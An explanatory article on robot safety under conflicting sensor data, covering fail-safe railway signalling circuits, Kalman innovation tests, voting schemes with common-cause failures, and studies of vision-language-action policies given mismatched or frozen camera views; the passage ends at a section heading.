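# Conflicting sensor data in robots: fail-safe and fail-dangerous control

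## What fail-safe and fail-dangerous mean for a robot

A machine is fail-safe when its designers have arranged for the failures they considered to lead to a safe state, in which the hazard in question cannot cause harm. It is fail-dangerous when a likely failure permits or causes the harmful action, whether or not anyone designed it that way. The terms come largely from railway signalling, where a red signal is an obvious safe state. Both ideas also apply to mobile robots, with the added difficulty that a robot's sensors can give conflicting information about whether its next movement will hurt anyone.

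A robot carrying goods through a warehouse is about to roll forward down an aisle. Its camera's recognition software reports a person in the path, but its lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, reports that the path is clear. In a fraction of a second, the robot will either move or stay put. Engineers can call this a sensor conflict, meaning that two or more inputs cannot all be true at the same moment, even allowing for their stated errors. If the camera puts the person at 3.0 metres and the lidar measures 3.1, there is no conflict if either can be off by twenty centimetres.

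Either the camera or the lidar could be wrong. The camera system might detect a life-size figure printed on a carton as a person. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) deals with indoor robots whose lidar scans go wrong near reflective surfaces, pass through glass, or miss objects outside the laser's scanning plane.

### The control loop, and what counts as a failure

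A robot's controller runs a loop in which it senses, estimates where things are, chooses a motion and acts on it. The robot in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) is a typical small example. A depth camera finds pedestrians and supplies their relative positions and velocities 15 times a second, a 3D lidar measures the distance to the walls, and a central program sends speed commands to the wheels 50 times a second. A separate 2D lidar is a redundant collision detector for emergencies. The program sends three or four commands for each pedestrian update, and a robot moving at one metre per second covers nearly seven centimetres between updates.

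A disagreement between sensors can also get lost in the loop's estimating step. If that step merges camera and lidar data into a single map and uses the lidar reading where the two conflict, the planner receives a map showing an empty aisle, with no trace of the camera's detection. The choosing step may then work correctly but rely on bad information.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. If dirt on the lidar's window leads the robot to drive into a person, the dirt is the fault, the wrong distance in memory is the error, and the collision is the failure. Which term applies depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When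 the lidar wrongly reports a clear path, that report is a failure of the lidar but only a fault in the robot as a whole, which may still avoid a failure if the camera's report is enough to keep the wheels stopped.

Railway engineers classify failures by whether they can endanger traffic. Electropedia's *wrong-side failure* (2017), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes equipment that fails into "a less restrictive condition for the movement of traffic than is appropriate". Electropedia's *right-side failure* (2017) covers failures that cannot endanger traffic. A robot's lidar can fail either way. Missing a person is a wrong-side failure, while detecting an obstacle that isn't there causes a spurious trip, a stop when there was no danger. If the camera still detects the person and the robot stops, the rail equivalent is a protected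 wrong-side failure. ERA's *Protected wrong side failure* (2023), from the EU's rail agency, describes this as a case where another part of the signalling system still gives acceptable protection.

Britain's rail regulator, ORR, cites the Clapham Junction accident of December 1988 as a vivid example of an unprotected failure. Its *safety strategy chapter 11 signalling* (2025) records that the reforms afterwards included structured management of staff competence and limits on the working hours of safety-critical workers. These reforms changed how people work, which matters because whether equipment fails safely or dangerously depends on the people who install and maintain it.

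### Hadaway's two signal circuits

In *Fail Safe*, a paper read to fellow signal engineers in February 1967, H. W. Hadaway of London Transport explained how to design equipment to fail safely. His answer still applies to robots. He said that every signal engineer learned the term "fail safe" early but that, as far as he knew, it had no accepted definition. He defined it as a design quality of signalling equipment, and of the system around it, that "under failure conditions will provide safety for traffic".

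His building block was the track circuit. A current runs through the two rails of a section of line and holds up a relay, an electrically operated switch. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the rails, so the current bypasses the relay, which drops under gravity. A broken wire or a failed power supply also makes the relay drop. The circuit cannot distinguish these faults from a train, so the signal turns red for both.

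The conventional signal circuit extends the idea. Current has to pass through fuses, a contact on the signalman's lever and the contacts of several relays to reach the coil of the signal relay. The green lamp can light and the trainstop can go down only when that relay is energised. The trainstop is an arm beside the track that, when raised, engages a device on a passing train to apply the brakes. A break anywhere in the circuit makes the relay drop, which closes the contact that feeds the red lamp. Hadaway admitted that a red lamp is a weak point, since a filament can burn out and a driver has to notice the signal and obey it. The trainstop doesn't depend on the lamp or the driver, because a spring returns it to the raised position.

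Hadaway then drew, as an exercise, the circuit that a designer might produce if they knew nothing of fail-safe practice and cared only about saving power. Because the signal is green most of the time, the relay receives current only when the signal should be red. The track circuits carry current only when a train is present, and even the trainstop needs an energised magnet to raise it. The signal shows red and green correctly while everything works, but if the wire to the signal relay breaks, it stays green even with a train in the section ahead. Hadaway judged the risk of a false green so great that the circuit was "quite impracticable". A former colleague, R. J. Post, recalled him saying that he had struggled to draw it because he kept including fail-safe features without meaning to.

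The absence of current means something different in each of the two designs, and programmers face the same choice in a robot's software. Suppose the warehouse controller moves the robot unless it receives the message "person". This controller works like the power-saving circuit. An unplugged camera or crashed recognition software sends no message, so the robot moves. A controller that moves the robot only while it keeps receiving fresh confirmation that the floor is clear works like the conventional circuit, so a cut cable stops the robot.

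That fix is incomplete, because a lidar's "clear" reading depends largely on the absence of a nearby echo. A working lidar facing a sheet of glass can keep sending fresh "clear" readings. Hadaway's track circuit had a similar weakness. On rusty rails, a train's wheels may not make good contact, and then the relay stays up while the train is on the track, even though no wire has broken.

Hadaway's bad circuit, the power-saving design, is safer than the conventional one when stray current leaks into the signal circuit from a neighbouring one, a fault he called a false feed. A false feed may wrongly clear the signal in the conventional design, where current means green, but it stops the train in the power-saving design, where current means red. Hadaway called this "one very great merit". He still preferred the conventional design because broken wires, open contacts and lost supplies are the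 common faults, whereas accidental connections between independent circuits are less likely and engineers can guard against them separately. London Transport did so by running cables inside an earthed lead sheath, so that a live wire touching the sheath would blow a fuse.

Signal failures on American railroads in 1965 were mostly of the kind that such a design aims for. Hadaway reported 28,082 "false restrictive" failures and 52 "false proceed" failures, a ratio of about 540 to 1. These counts don't show how much of that ratio was due to the circuits, because there was no comparable railway with circuits designed to fail the other way.

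### Safe against which faults, and in which state?

If the better circuit is less safe than the worse one under a particular fault, then "fail-safe" means little until someone lists the faults. The engineers who discussed Hadaway's paper mostly accepted this. Lieutenant Colonel I. K. A. McNaughton, one of the government's railway inspecting officers, described a recent derailment near St Helens, in Lancashire, where points had moved under a train in what he called a perfectly acceptable fail-safe installation. The best explanation so far involved a hairline crack in a battery cell, a defective taped joint, and a long screw that had gone through a cable box and frayed the insulation on two cables, which then touched when a train shook them. McNaughton concluded that nobody could regard fail-safe as an absolute standard, and he wanted to define it as providing only "an acceptable standard of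 safety". A. A. Cardani suggested "fail to safety" instead, for a design that makes any failure as likely as possible to result in the least unsafe condition.

The taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues also qualifies the term, defining a fail-safe system as one whose failures are all minor "to an acceptable extent". The system's specification has to identify the classes of fault that its designers expect and the environment in which people will use it. They add that the specification can itself be faulty if it omits something. For the warehouse robot, the list of faults might include a cut camera cable and a stalled lidar motor but not glass doors. The robot would be fail-safe against everything on the list but would still drive at the person behind the door once it opened. Nobody can test a claim that a robot is fail-safe without a list of the faults it covers.

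The designer also has to work out what the safe state is, because standards do not specify it. One IEC standard, as quoted in a glossary from the industrial controls maker Schneider Electric, defines it only as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". Standing still with the brakes on is a good way for the robot in the aisle to avoid hitting the person, but it may not protect against some other hazard. Hadaway pointed out that railways get much of their safety by bringing trains to rest, which aircraft cannot do. A machine with no safe stop has to be fail-operational, meaning that it can keep performing its essential function after a failure.

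E. A. Rogers argued in the same discussion that even on a railway, right-side failures can create danger, because staff then have to move trains on human authority, which is less safe than letting the equipment do it. This conflicts with the standard definition of a right-side failure as one that cannot endanger traffic. Rogers seems to be right, at least if we count what happens after the stop. If a warehouse robot halts twenty times a shift for people who are not there, somebody will soon be walking into the aisle to restart it.

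A robot has options between carrying on and standing still. Electropedia's entry *safe fall-back state* (2017) describes a safe state that equipment reaches through a safety reaction, with reduced function. *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) describes a robot that does something similar. Its map marks a region as unknown, rather than free or blocked, where glare makes the depth readings untrustworthy. When the share of low-reliability readings passes 40 percent, the robot slows to 0.15 metres per second to look again. A related term for automated vehicles and robots is minimal risk condition, the stable state that the machine tries to reach when it cannot safely continue its task. For the warehouse robot, this might be a halt at the side of the aisle.

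Stops also differ in what it takes to restart the robot. After an ordinary protective stop, the robot can resume by itself once the aisle is clear. A lockout is a shutdown that the controller cannot reverse, so a person has to reset it. A destructive shutdown destroys a part, such as a fuse or the controller itself, so the robot needs repair before it can restart.

### Parts that check one another

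A component can help by being fail-silent, which means it gives either correct output or none. A fail-silent lidar would stop sending data rather than send a false "clear". Whether this is safe depends on how the receiver interprets the missing output, as it did in Hadaway's circuits. A controller that treats missing data as an empty aisle could cause a collision.

Another approach is to add channels and have them vote. In M-out-of-N voting, the machine stops when at least M of its N channels signal a stop. Under a one-out-of-two rule (1oo2), the camera alone is enough to keep the warehouse robot from moving, but under two-out-of-two the robot moves. Two-out-of-three (2oo3) needs a third sensor. Hadaway described the same tradeoff with relay contacts. Two contacts in series guard better against a false green signal but cause more needless red ones, while two in parallel do the opposite.

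Extra channels help less if one cause can make several of them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. To address this, *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes a design for orchard machines that work near pedestrians, with several sensors, several algorithms for each sensor and an independent channel for every sensor. It advises against using the same neural network for segmentation (marking which parts of the data belong to a person) on both lidar and camera data. If that network has never learned to recognise a crouching fruit picker, both channels will miss the person.

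A safety monitor is a separate, simpler component that can veto or replace the main controller's command. The rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) has one. Its camera images go only to the high-performance controller. The monitor and its back-up controller use only lidar, with the scan reduced to three distances, straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. This is a reasonable choice because lidar measures distance directly, while camera estimates of distance have larger errors. But in the warehouse scene, that monitor would register a clear path, because the evidence of the person would reach only the controller that the monitor can overrule.

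### Three kinds of conflict

In the warehouse scene, the sensors disagree about whether someone is there. Designers often decide in advance how a robot will resolve such conflicts. In *Memory-Aware Multi-Sensor Perception for Efficient and Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the robot looks for movable obstacles by the shape of lidar returns, and keeps a candidate only if enough of the neighbouring laser points fall inside the outline of a movable object in the camera image. This rule is meant to stop the robot from treating a pillar as a pedestrian, but if the camera software misses a real pedestrian, the robot also discards the lidar candidate for that person. The camera can therefore overrule the lidar on every cycle, even when no part has failed.

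Sensor data can also conflict with a planned action. For example, the camera and the lidar may agree that a person is standing in the aisle while the route plan still directs the robot forward, perhaps because the shift schedule lists the aisle as closed to people. The sensor readings are not in doubt, so adding more sensors would not help. Safety depends on whether the control system lets those readings block the command, and how quickly it does so when new commands are sent 50 times a second.

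The hardest conflicts are between two duties, and they can arise even when all the sensors agree and the plan is up to date. For example, a robot that stands still to protect the person ahead may be blocking a fire exit. Railways faced a similar conflict with catch points, which derail runaway wagons on a rising gradient. R. A. Hope, assistant editor of *The Railway Gazette*, told Hadaway's meeting that they "turned a possible accident into a certain accident", and he named two accidents, at Inverkeithing and Pitsea, that he said would not have happened without them. He asked whether catch points prevented more harm than they caused, but could not answer with figures. A robot's designers have to settle such questions in advance by ranking the duties, because the robot will act on some ranking even if nobody chose it deliberately.

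A robot with no broken part can still do harm. Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot programmed it to trust the lidar over the camera about obstacles, because lidar measures distance better. A worker on a ladder leans into the aisle, above the plane that the laser sweeps. The camera software correctly reports a person, and the lidar correctly reports nothing in its plane. The robot follows the lidar and drives into the worker, though every component would pass a test afterwards. Avižienis and colleagues recognize that a service can fail in this way, because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

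## How a controller detects that its sensors disagree

The warehouse robot's controller can respond to a conflict between the camera and the lidar only if it compares their readings. To do this, the software aligns the readings in time and space, predicts each sensor's reading, and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. It then checks whether the difference is larger than ordinary errors would explain, and usually waits to see whether it persists.

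### Lining up the readings

Two sensors on a moving robot rarely measure at the same instant. If the camera software takes 100 milliseconds to process a frame while the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, the robot moves 15 centimetres before the result arrives, and a fresh lidar reading will put a person ahead 15 centimetres closer than the camera does. The error is worse when the robot turns. At 90 degrees a second, it rotates 9 degrees in the same time, which shifts an object five metres away sideways by nearly 80 centimetres. The usual remedy is to timestamp each reading when the sensor takes it, using one shared clock, and to work out where the robot was at that moment.

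The software converts every reading into a common set of coordinates, using the position and angle of each sensor on the robot's body. If a knock bends a sensor's bracket by one degree, an object ten metres away appears to move 17 centimetres. Errors like this can make two working sensors appear to disagree, or hide a real disagreement.

### Predicting what a sensor should report

A controller can check a sensor most simply by comparing its readings with those of another sensor of the same kind. Two range finders mounted side by side and pointing at the same wall should report the same distance, to within their combined errors. This comparison needs no model of the robot or its surroundings, but it cannot identify which sensor is wrong. This is one reason designers add a third sensor and take a vote among the three.

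Engineers can also use a physical model and other measurements to calculate what a sensor should report, a method called analytical redundancy. Suppose a robot's last range reading put a wall 10.075 metres away, and its wheel sensors show that it has since driven towards the wall at 1.5 metres per second for a twentieth of a second. The range finder should now read 10.0 metres, so the controller can check it without a second range finder. The same method can link sensors that measure different quantities, such as a motor's current and the acceleration of the arm it drives. However, the model can also be wrong. If the wheels slip on a wet floor, the prediction will be off and a working range finder will appear faulty.

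### The innovation test

The difference between a reading and its prediction is a residual. In a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the robot's state and of that estimate's uncertainty, engineers call it the innovation. Its size means little by itself, because a difference that would be alarming from a precise lidar may be routine from a cheap ultrasonic sensor. The normalised innovation test therefore divides the squared difference by the variance that the designer expects it to have:

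d² = (z − ẑ)² / S

Here z is the reading, ẑ is the prediction, and S is the sum of their variances. If the predicted range is 10.0 metres with a variance of 0.04 m² and the measured range is 9.2 metres with a variance of 0.05 m², then S is 0.09 m² and d² is (9.2 − 10.0)² / 0.09, or about 7.1. The 80-centimetre difference is about 2.7 times the typical difference of 30 centimetres.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It then exceeds 6.63 for one healthy reading in a hundred and 10.83 for one in a thousand. Engineers call these thresholds the 99 percent and 99.9 percent gates. The d² of the 9.2-metre reading falls between them, so the reading counts as a conflict only if the designer chose the 99 percent gate. When the software tests several quantities together, S becomes a matrix and the gates rise. For two quantities,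 the 99 percent gate is 9.21.

The result also depends heavily on S. If the designer had set the range finder's variance at 0.20 instead of 0.05, d² would have been 2.7 and the reading would have passed both gates. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) gives a way to check S. In a well-tuned filter, the average of d², divided by the number of measured quantities, should be close to one. A higher average suggests a bias or that the assumed errors are too small, and a lower one suggests that they are too large.

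Many filters discard readings that fail the gate, which can make that check misleading. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the accepted readings no longer follow the chi-square distribution, because the gate cuts off its tail. For a single measured quantity and a 99 percent gate, the accepted values of d² average about 0.92 instead of 1, even when the filter is perfectly tuned. An engineer who concluded from the low average that S was too large, and reduced it, would make the filter underestimate its uncertainty.

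Designers who do not want to assume a bell curve can use a looser bound. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) sets its threshold with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution whose mean and variance are known. In the usual form of the inequality for a single quantity, guaranteeing at most 1 percent false alarms requires a gate of d² = 100, so the warehouse robot would ignore any range difference smaller than three metres.

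### How long to wait

At 20 readings a second, a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces a false alarm every five seconds on average. The usual fix is to require several failed readings in a row. If each reading's error is independent of the last, the chance that three particular readings all fail the 99 percent gate is 0.01 cubed, or one in a million. The table shows the effect of this requirement on a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second. The delays assume a fault that starts just after a reading and is large enough to fail the gate every time.

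| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Longest delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading fails the 99% gate | 5 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 7.5 cm |
| Three in a row fail the 99% gate | 14 hours | 0.15 seconds | 22.5 cm |
| One reading fails the 99.9% gate | 50 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 7.5 cm |
| Three in a row fail the 99.9% gate | 19 months | 0.15 seconds | 22.5 cm |

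On these figures, waiting for three readings is well worth it, because it adds only 15 centimetres of travel and makes false alarms about ten thousand times rarer at the 99 percent gate. But a moderate fault takes longer to detect. If the range finder develops a constant error of 80 centimetres and the prediction doesn't adapt to it, random noise brings nearly half of the readings back inside that gate. The robot then needs about 12 readings, on average, to get three failures in a row, by which time it has travelled 90 centimetres.

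The 14-hour and 19-month figures also assume that errors are independent, which real errors often are not. Dirt on a lidar's window affects every reading until somebody wipes it off, and a slipping wheel spoils a series of predictions. Suppose that 1 percent of healthy readings still fail the gate, but that each failure makes the next reading 50 percent likely to fail. An alarm triggered by three failures in a row would then go off falsely about every 40 seconds instead of every 14 hours. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) explicitly assumes independent, normally distributed residuals when it derives the false-alarm rate of a chi-square detector. An engineer who cannot defend that assumption should count false alarms in recordings from a working robot, since multiplying probabilities will give a false-alarm rate that is far too low.

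A practical detector may use different waiting times for different conclusions. In *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a set number of consecutive failed samples changes a robot's label from healthy to suspect, and a longer run changes it to fault. The label moves back towards healthy only after a run of passing samples, so that it doesn't keep switching when d² stays close to the gate. The detector also flags a robot whose progress has stalled, even if d² looks normal. This seems wise, because a filter that has adapted to a stall will predict it correctly, and d² will stay low.

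The same detector stops declaring new faults while the filter's uncertainty is too large. This is reasonable because few readings are inconsistent with a vague prediction. But during that time, the absence of an alarm gives no information about the sensors, just as a dead wire in Hadaway's power-saving circuit gave none about the track.

### Disagreement with nothing broken

Different types of sensors respond to different physical properties, so they can disagree even when all of them work as designed. An ultrasonic sensor detects a glass door that a lidar misses. In fog, droplets scatter some of the lidar's light back and create false near echoes. Fog also reduces the contrast of the camera image, but it affects radar much less because radar waves are longer. A pallet may block a lidar at ankle height but not a camera on a mast. Processing delay, as with the camera that lags by 100 milliseconds,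 can make a moving person appear in two places.

A sensor's limited field of view can cause trouble even at very short range. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) tested robot-control policies that combine camera images with a touch sensor on the gripper. When the robot tried to thread a nut onto a screw, the back of a gripper finger collided hard with the object, but the touch sensor didn't cover that side and never registered the contact. The sensor correctly reported no contact on its own surface, but a controller would have been wrong to infer from this that there had been no collision.

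The controller therefore has to predict what each sensor should detect. If the camera reports a person standing on the floor three metres ahead with nothing in between, the lidar should return echoes from their legs, so a clear lidar reading conflicts with the camera's. The lidar should return no echoes from the worker leaning from the ladder, so a clear reading in that case is consistent with the camera's. Software can distinguish these cases only if it has a record of what each sensor covers. Glass is harder to account for, because the software would have to know that the glass was there.

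Ordinary changes in how people use a machine can look like faults. *SPECTRA* (2026) describes a system that monitors structures by comparing their measured response with a digital twin, a simulation of the healthy structure. A change in operating conditions can push a statistical index over its limit even when there is no damage. The system therefore raises an alarm only if the index exceeds its limit and the response differs from the simulation by more than a set amount, both for several consecutive time windows.

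An attacker who can manipulate a sensor's surroundings or its data can also create a conflict deliberately.

### Sensors that are wrong together

A small d² shows that a reading agrees with a prediction, but both can be wrong because of a common-cause failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, points out that redundant components may share software, communication links, calibration or power.

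Analytical redundancy has a further problem in that the prediction often comes partly from the sensor being tested. Suppose a range finder's readings drift by one centimetre a second, and the robot has nothing else to fix its position. The filter absorbs each reading into its estimate, so the next prediction drifts too. Each innovation contains only a millimetre or so of drift, against typical errors of 30 centimetres. After a minute the estimate is about 60 centimetres out, and the test has not detected the drift.

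*Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (2026) describes a related limit mathematically. Its test must work when the system's starting state is unknown, so it removes from the data anything an unusual starting state could explain. This can also remove part of the fault, leaving only the rest to be detected. In simulations, the test detected later faults more reliably than early ones because more of a later fault remained, but the detection probability levelled off at 0.96.

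### Robot policies given contradictory images

The methods above all depend on software with an explicit prediction and gate. Many newer robots instead run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. Researchers train these models largely on recorded demonstrations of successful tasks, in which the cameras normally work and agree. A VLA has no step that calculates a residual unless engineers add one.

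In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when two camera views disagree. They used two vision-language-action models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, each with one camera overlooking the scene and another on the robot's wrist. In one test, they paired the current view from one camera with the other camera's view from ten frames earlier. In another, they moved the target object by three centimetres in only one view. They compared the movements each model proposed with those it proposed when the views matched.

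With the ten-frame lag, π0.5's proposals were closer to the wrist camera's version in 77 percent of cases early in a task, but closer to the scene camera's version in 61.5 percent while the robot was carrying the object. These figures are for the variant that also received proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own position. GR00T's proposals were closer to the wrist camera's version at every stage, by margins of 52.5 to 88.5 percent. The scoring assigned each proposal to the nearer version, so a compromise between the two still counted as following one camera.

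In the test with the moved object, π0.5 relied mostly on the wrist camera at close range. When the gripper was within six centimetres of the target, moving the object in the wrist view alone produced a median of 87 percent of the full change in the model's proposed movement, while moving it in the scene view alone produced 3 percent. At 24 to 40 centimetres, the medians were 61 and 38 percent. Relying on the wrist camera at close range makes some sense, but nothing in the result suggests that either model detected a conflict. The models followed one view or blended the two, and they had no output for signalling that the views disagreed. Each produced only seven numbers, three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

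Mirrors create the same kind of conflict without any tampering. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told a robot arm to touch a box and placed a mirror so that the colour camera's image showed two boxes. Ordinary glass mirrors don't reflect the long-wave infrared that a thermal camera detects, so the thermal image showed only the real box. The researchers trained four versions of a GR00T model, each with a different set of sensors, without mirrors in the training data. They then scored each version's first proposed movement. In normal light, the colour-only version chose correctly in 2 of 20 trials. Adding a thermal camera raised this to 12, but the version with colour, thermal and depth cameras was correct in only 4.

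More sensors therefore did not reliably help. This may be because the mirror also fooled the depth camera, so that two of the three inputs supported the false box, but the experiment did not test this. The samples are also small, and the four versions succeeded in only 8 to 13 of 20 trials on the simpler single-box test. A separate safety filter, which blocked movements towards a modelled wall, raised the mirror scores to between 11 and 19. The filter contained no information about mirrors, so the higher scores aren't evidence that the models had resolved the conflict.

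### An old image can be worse than none

A frozen camera is harder to detect than a dead one because it keeps sending a plausible but outdated image. Suh and colleagues compared the two faults in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 450 runs per condition. The model π0.5 succeeded in 93.1 percent of runs with working cameras. Its success rate fell to 28.9 percent when the scene camera was black and 5.8 percent when it was frozen. With the wrist camera, the rate fell to 13.1 percent when black and 3.6 percent when frozen.

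The difference in physical risk between black and frozen images is larger than the success rates suggest. In a subset of 150 runs per condition, with the wrist camera failing at the start, π0.5 displaced objects other than its target in 5.3 percent of runs with a black image and 42.7 percent with a frozen one. The simulator recorded sustained forces above 100 newtons in none of the black-image runs and 36 percent of the frozen-image runs. With GR00T, at least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3 percent of black-image runs and 82 percent of frozen-image runs.

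For the first second after the wrist image froze, both models moved in almost the same direction as they would have with a working camera, because the image was still nearly correct. By about three seconds, the direction of their commands was almost unrelated to the normal one. The robot's own position readings contradicted the image throughout, since the arm was moving and the picture wasn't. Supplying those readings to π0.5 gave it evidence of the conflict but barely improved its success with a frozen wrist camera, and it touched non-target objects in 19.5 percent of time steps, compared with 12.6 percent without the readings.

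Trials on a real WidowX arm partly matched the simulation. π0.5 controlled the arm to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, in nine when the scene camera's image was black, and in five when that image was frozen. It failed every trial when the wrist camera had either fault. Freezing had brought the simulated arm closer to its joint limits, but it did not consistently do so with the real arm.

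Training may explain some of this dependence on particular inputs. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) argues that a network trained to imitate demonstrations tends to rely on proprioception because doing so easily reduces the training error, so it learns less from the images. *CoRE-VLA* (2026) warns that a policy can be similarly brittle if it relies too much on an extra sensor that later goes missing. Making a policy more robust to disturbances in one input doesn't necessarily protect it against disturbances in the others. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested an existing method for making VLAs more robust to visual disturbances and found no improvement when the disturbance was in a non-visual input.

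### Instructions that contradict the scene

A VLA's camera images can also show that its instruction is impossible. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight models instructions that contradicted themselves, named absent objects, described false spatial relations or required physically impossible actions. They built 2,826 such tasks from LIBERO, ran each from five starting positions, and paired every run with one in which the same model received a valid instruction.

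The models often carried on with the original task. π0.5 completed it in 94.5 percent of the valid runs and 77.2 percent of the contradictory ones. OpenVLA's rate fell much further, from 78.7 to 22.5 percent. To check whether the model was refusing the bad instruction, Hou and colleagues examined the runs in which a model failed under the contradictory instruction but had succeeded under the valid one. In these runs, OpenVLA still covered an average of 69 percent of its usual approach to the original target, and its first 20 actions closely resembled the normal ones. Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence, in which the robot keeps pursuing the task but fails to complete it. Unlike a refusal, this could endanger a person whose hand is near the target.

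Telling the models to check the task's premises and hold back if they found a conflict did not reliably help. The prompt mostly made one model, π0-FAST, worse overall. Its completion of the original task under contradictory instructions fell by 20.8 percentage points, but its success with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points.

### Adding an explicit check

Since these policies don't reliably expose conflicts, engineers can put a detector in front of them. Suh and colleagues needed only a crude one for the faults in their simulation. It triggered when every pixel was black or when an image exactly repeated the previous one. Responding to a fault was harder than detecting it. The software replaced the failed camera's data inside the network with an average computed from normal images. This raised π0.5's successes from 9 to 102 out of 150 when the scene camera froze, but reduced them from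 103 to 71 when the wrist camera froze around the moment of grasping.

An exact-repeat test would also miss a delayed video stream, because its frames keep changing. Detecting the delay requires comparing the images with the arm's movements. Suh and colleagues cite ActFovea, a system that checks images, robot state and commands against one another and triggers a safe failure when old frames repeat.

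*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies cameras that stop sending frames partway through a task. Its benchmark has 18 simulated kitchen tasks in 900 scenes, and counts only the scenes that a model can solve with every camera working. GR00T N1.5 solved 405 of the 900. When the wrist camera stopped 30 percent of the way through, the model solved only 16.3 percent of the pick-and-place scenes it had solved with every camera working. It solved 16.5 percent when it lost both wider-view cameras, and none when it lost all vision.

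MINT trains the model with missing camera views and can temporarily replace a lost view with a predicted one. If the wider-view cameras fail, a second network predicts what they would have shown, and also predicts the image from the wrist camera, which is still working. The software compares that predicted wrist image with the real one. If they differ too much, or if any of three other checks fails, it stops using the predicted views for the rest of the task. This is analytical redundancy with a learned model in place of a physical one. MINT raised GR00T N1.5's retained successes on pick-and-place tasks from 16.5 to 62.2 percent after an early loss of the wider views, but π0.5 did slightly worse with MINT on the same tasks after an early loss of the wrist camera.

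The wrist image can confirm a prediction only about the part of the scene it covers. If someone walks up to the robot after the wider-view cameras fail, the predicted images will probably not show that person, and the wrist comparison may still pass.

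## How redundant sensors are voted on, and when the majority is wrong

Once the warehouse robot's controller detects a conflict, it needs a rule for combining the readings. Some rules count votes for a stop, and others pick one of the readings as the value to use. All of them assume a limit on how many sensors can be wrong at once. Airliners have used such rules for decades, and accident investigators have published detailed accounts of cases where the rules failed.

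### The chance of a missed danger and of a needless stop

Suppose each channel misses a danger with probability p and reports a nonexistent one with probability q, and that the channels make these errors independently. A robot with one channel (1oo1) then misses a danger with probability p and trips spuriously with probability q.

Under 1oo2, either channel can stop the robot, so it misses a danger only if both channels do, which has probability p². But a false alarm from either channel also stops it. The chance that neither raises a false alarm is (1 − q)², so the chance of a spurious trip is 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q². Under 2oo2, the robot stops only if both channels signal a stop, so it misses a danger with probability 2p − p² and stops needlessly with probability q².

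A robot with two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting misses a danger if at least two of its three channels miss it. If each channel independently misses the danger with probability p, the probability that exactly two miss it is 3p²(1 − p), because there are three possible pairs, and the probability that all three miss it is p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³. By the same reasoning, the probability of a spurious trip is 3q² − 2q³, where q is the probability that a single channel trips spuriously.

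The table uses a p of 0.001 and a q of 0.01. Its last column drops the assumption that missed dangers are independent.

| Rule | Missed danger | Spurious trip | Missed danger if 5% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1oo2 | 0.000001 | 0.0199 | 0.000051 |
| 2oo2 | 0.001999 | 0.0001 | 0.00195 |
| 2oo3 | 0.000003 | 0.000298 | 0.000053 |

If the robot makes 1,000 trips a day down an empty aisle, with one decision per trip, 1oo2 stops it needlessly about 20 times a day, and 2oo3 does so about once every three days. The third channel costs money, and if errors are independent, 2oo3 misses three times as many dangers as 1oo2, though still fewer than 1/300 as many as a single channel. 2oo2 misses twice as many dangers as a single channel, so it makes sense only where needless stops are a greater worry than missed dangers.

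### When several channels miss the same danger

Suppose 5 percent of each channel's missed dangers are common-cause failures that affect every channel, such as those caused by thick dust in the warehouse. The probability that every channel misses a danger through a common-cause failure is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. The other 95 percent of misses are still independent, so the probability that two channels both miss a danger independently is 0.00095², or about 0.0000009.

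If the two channels in a 1oo2 system failed independently, the robot would miss one danger in a million, which is the product of the channels' probabilities. The shared term is 50 times as large, so the robot would miss about one in 20,000.

Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Extra copies of the sensor cannot reduce the shared term, so in this example no number of copies can reduce missed dangers more than 20-fold compared with one channel. For the shared term to be as small as the independent one under 1oo2, the beta factor would have to equal p, meaning only one miss in a thousand could have a shared cause. This would be very hard to demonstrate from experience, because a good sensor does not miss the thousands of dangers engineers would need to study.

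Shared causes also strengthen the case for 2oo3 over 1oo2. If errors are independent, 2oo3 misses three times as many dangers as 1oo2, but when shared causes are included, the rates are almost equal, at 53 and 51 misses per million. False alarms can also have shared causes. If 5 percent of them did, the spurious-trip probability for 2oo3 would rise from about 0.0003 to 0.0008, still about a twenty-fifth of 1oo2's.

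### Choosing one value from several

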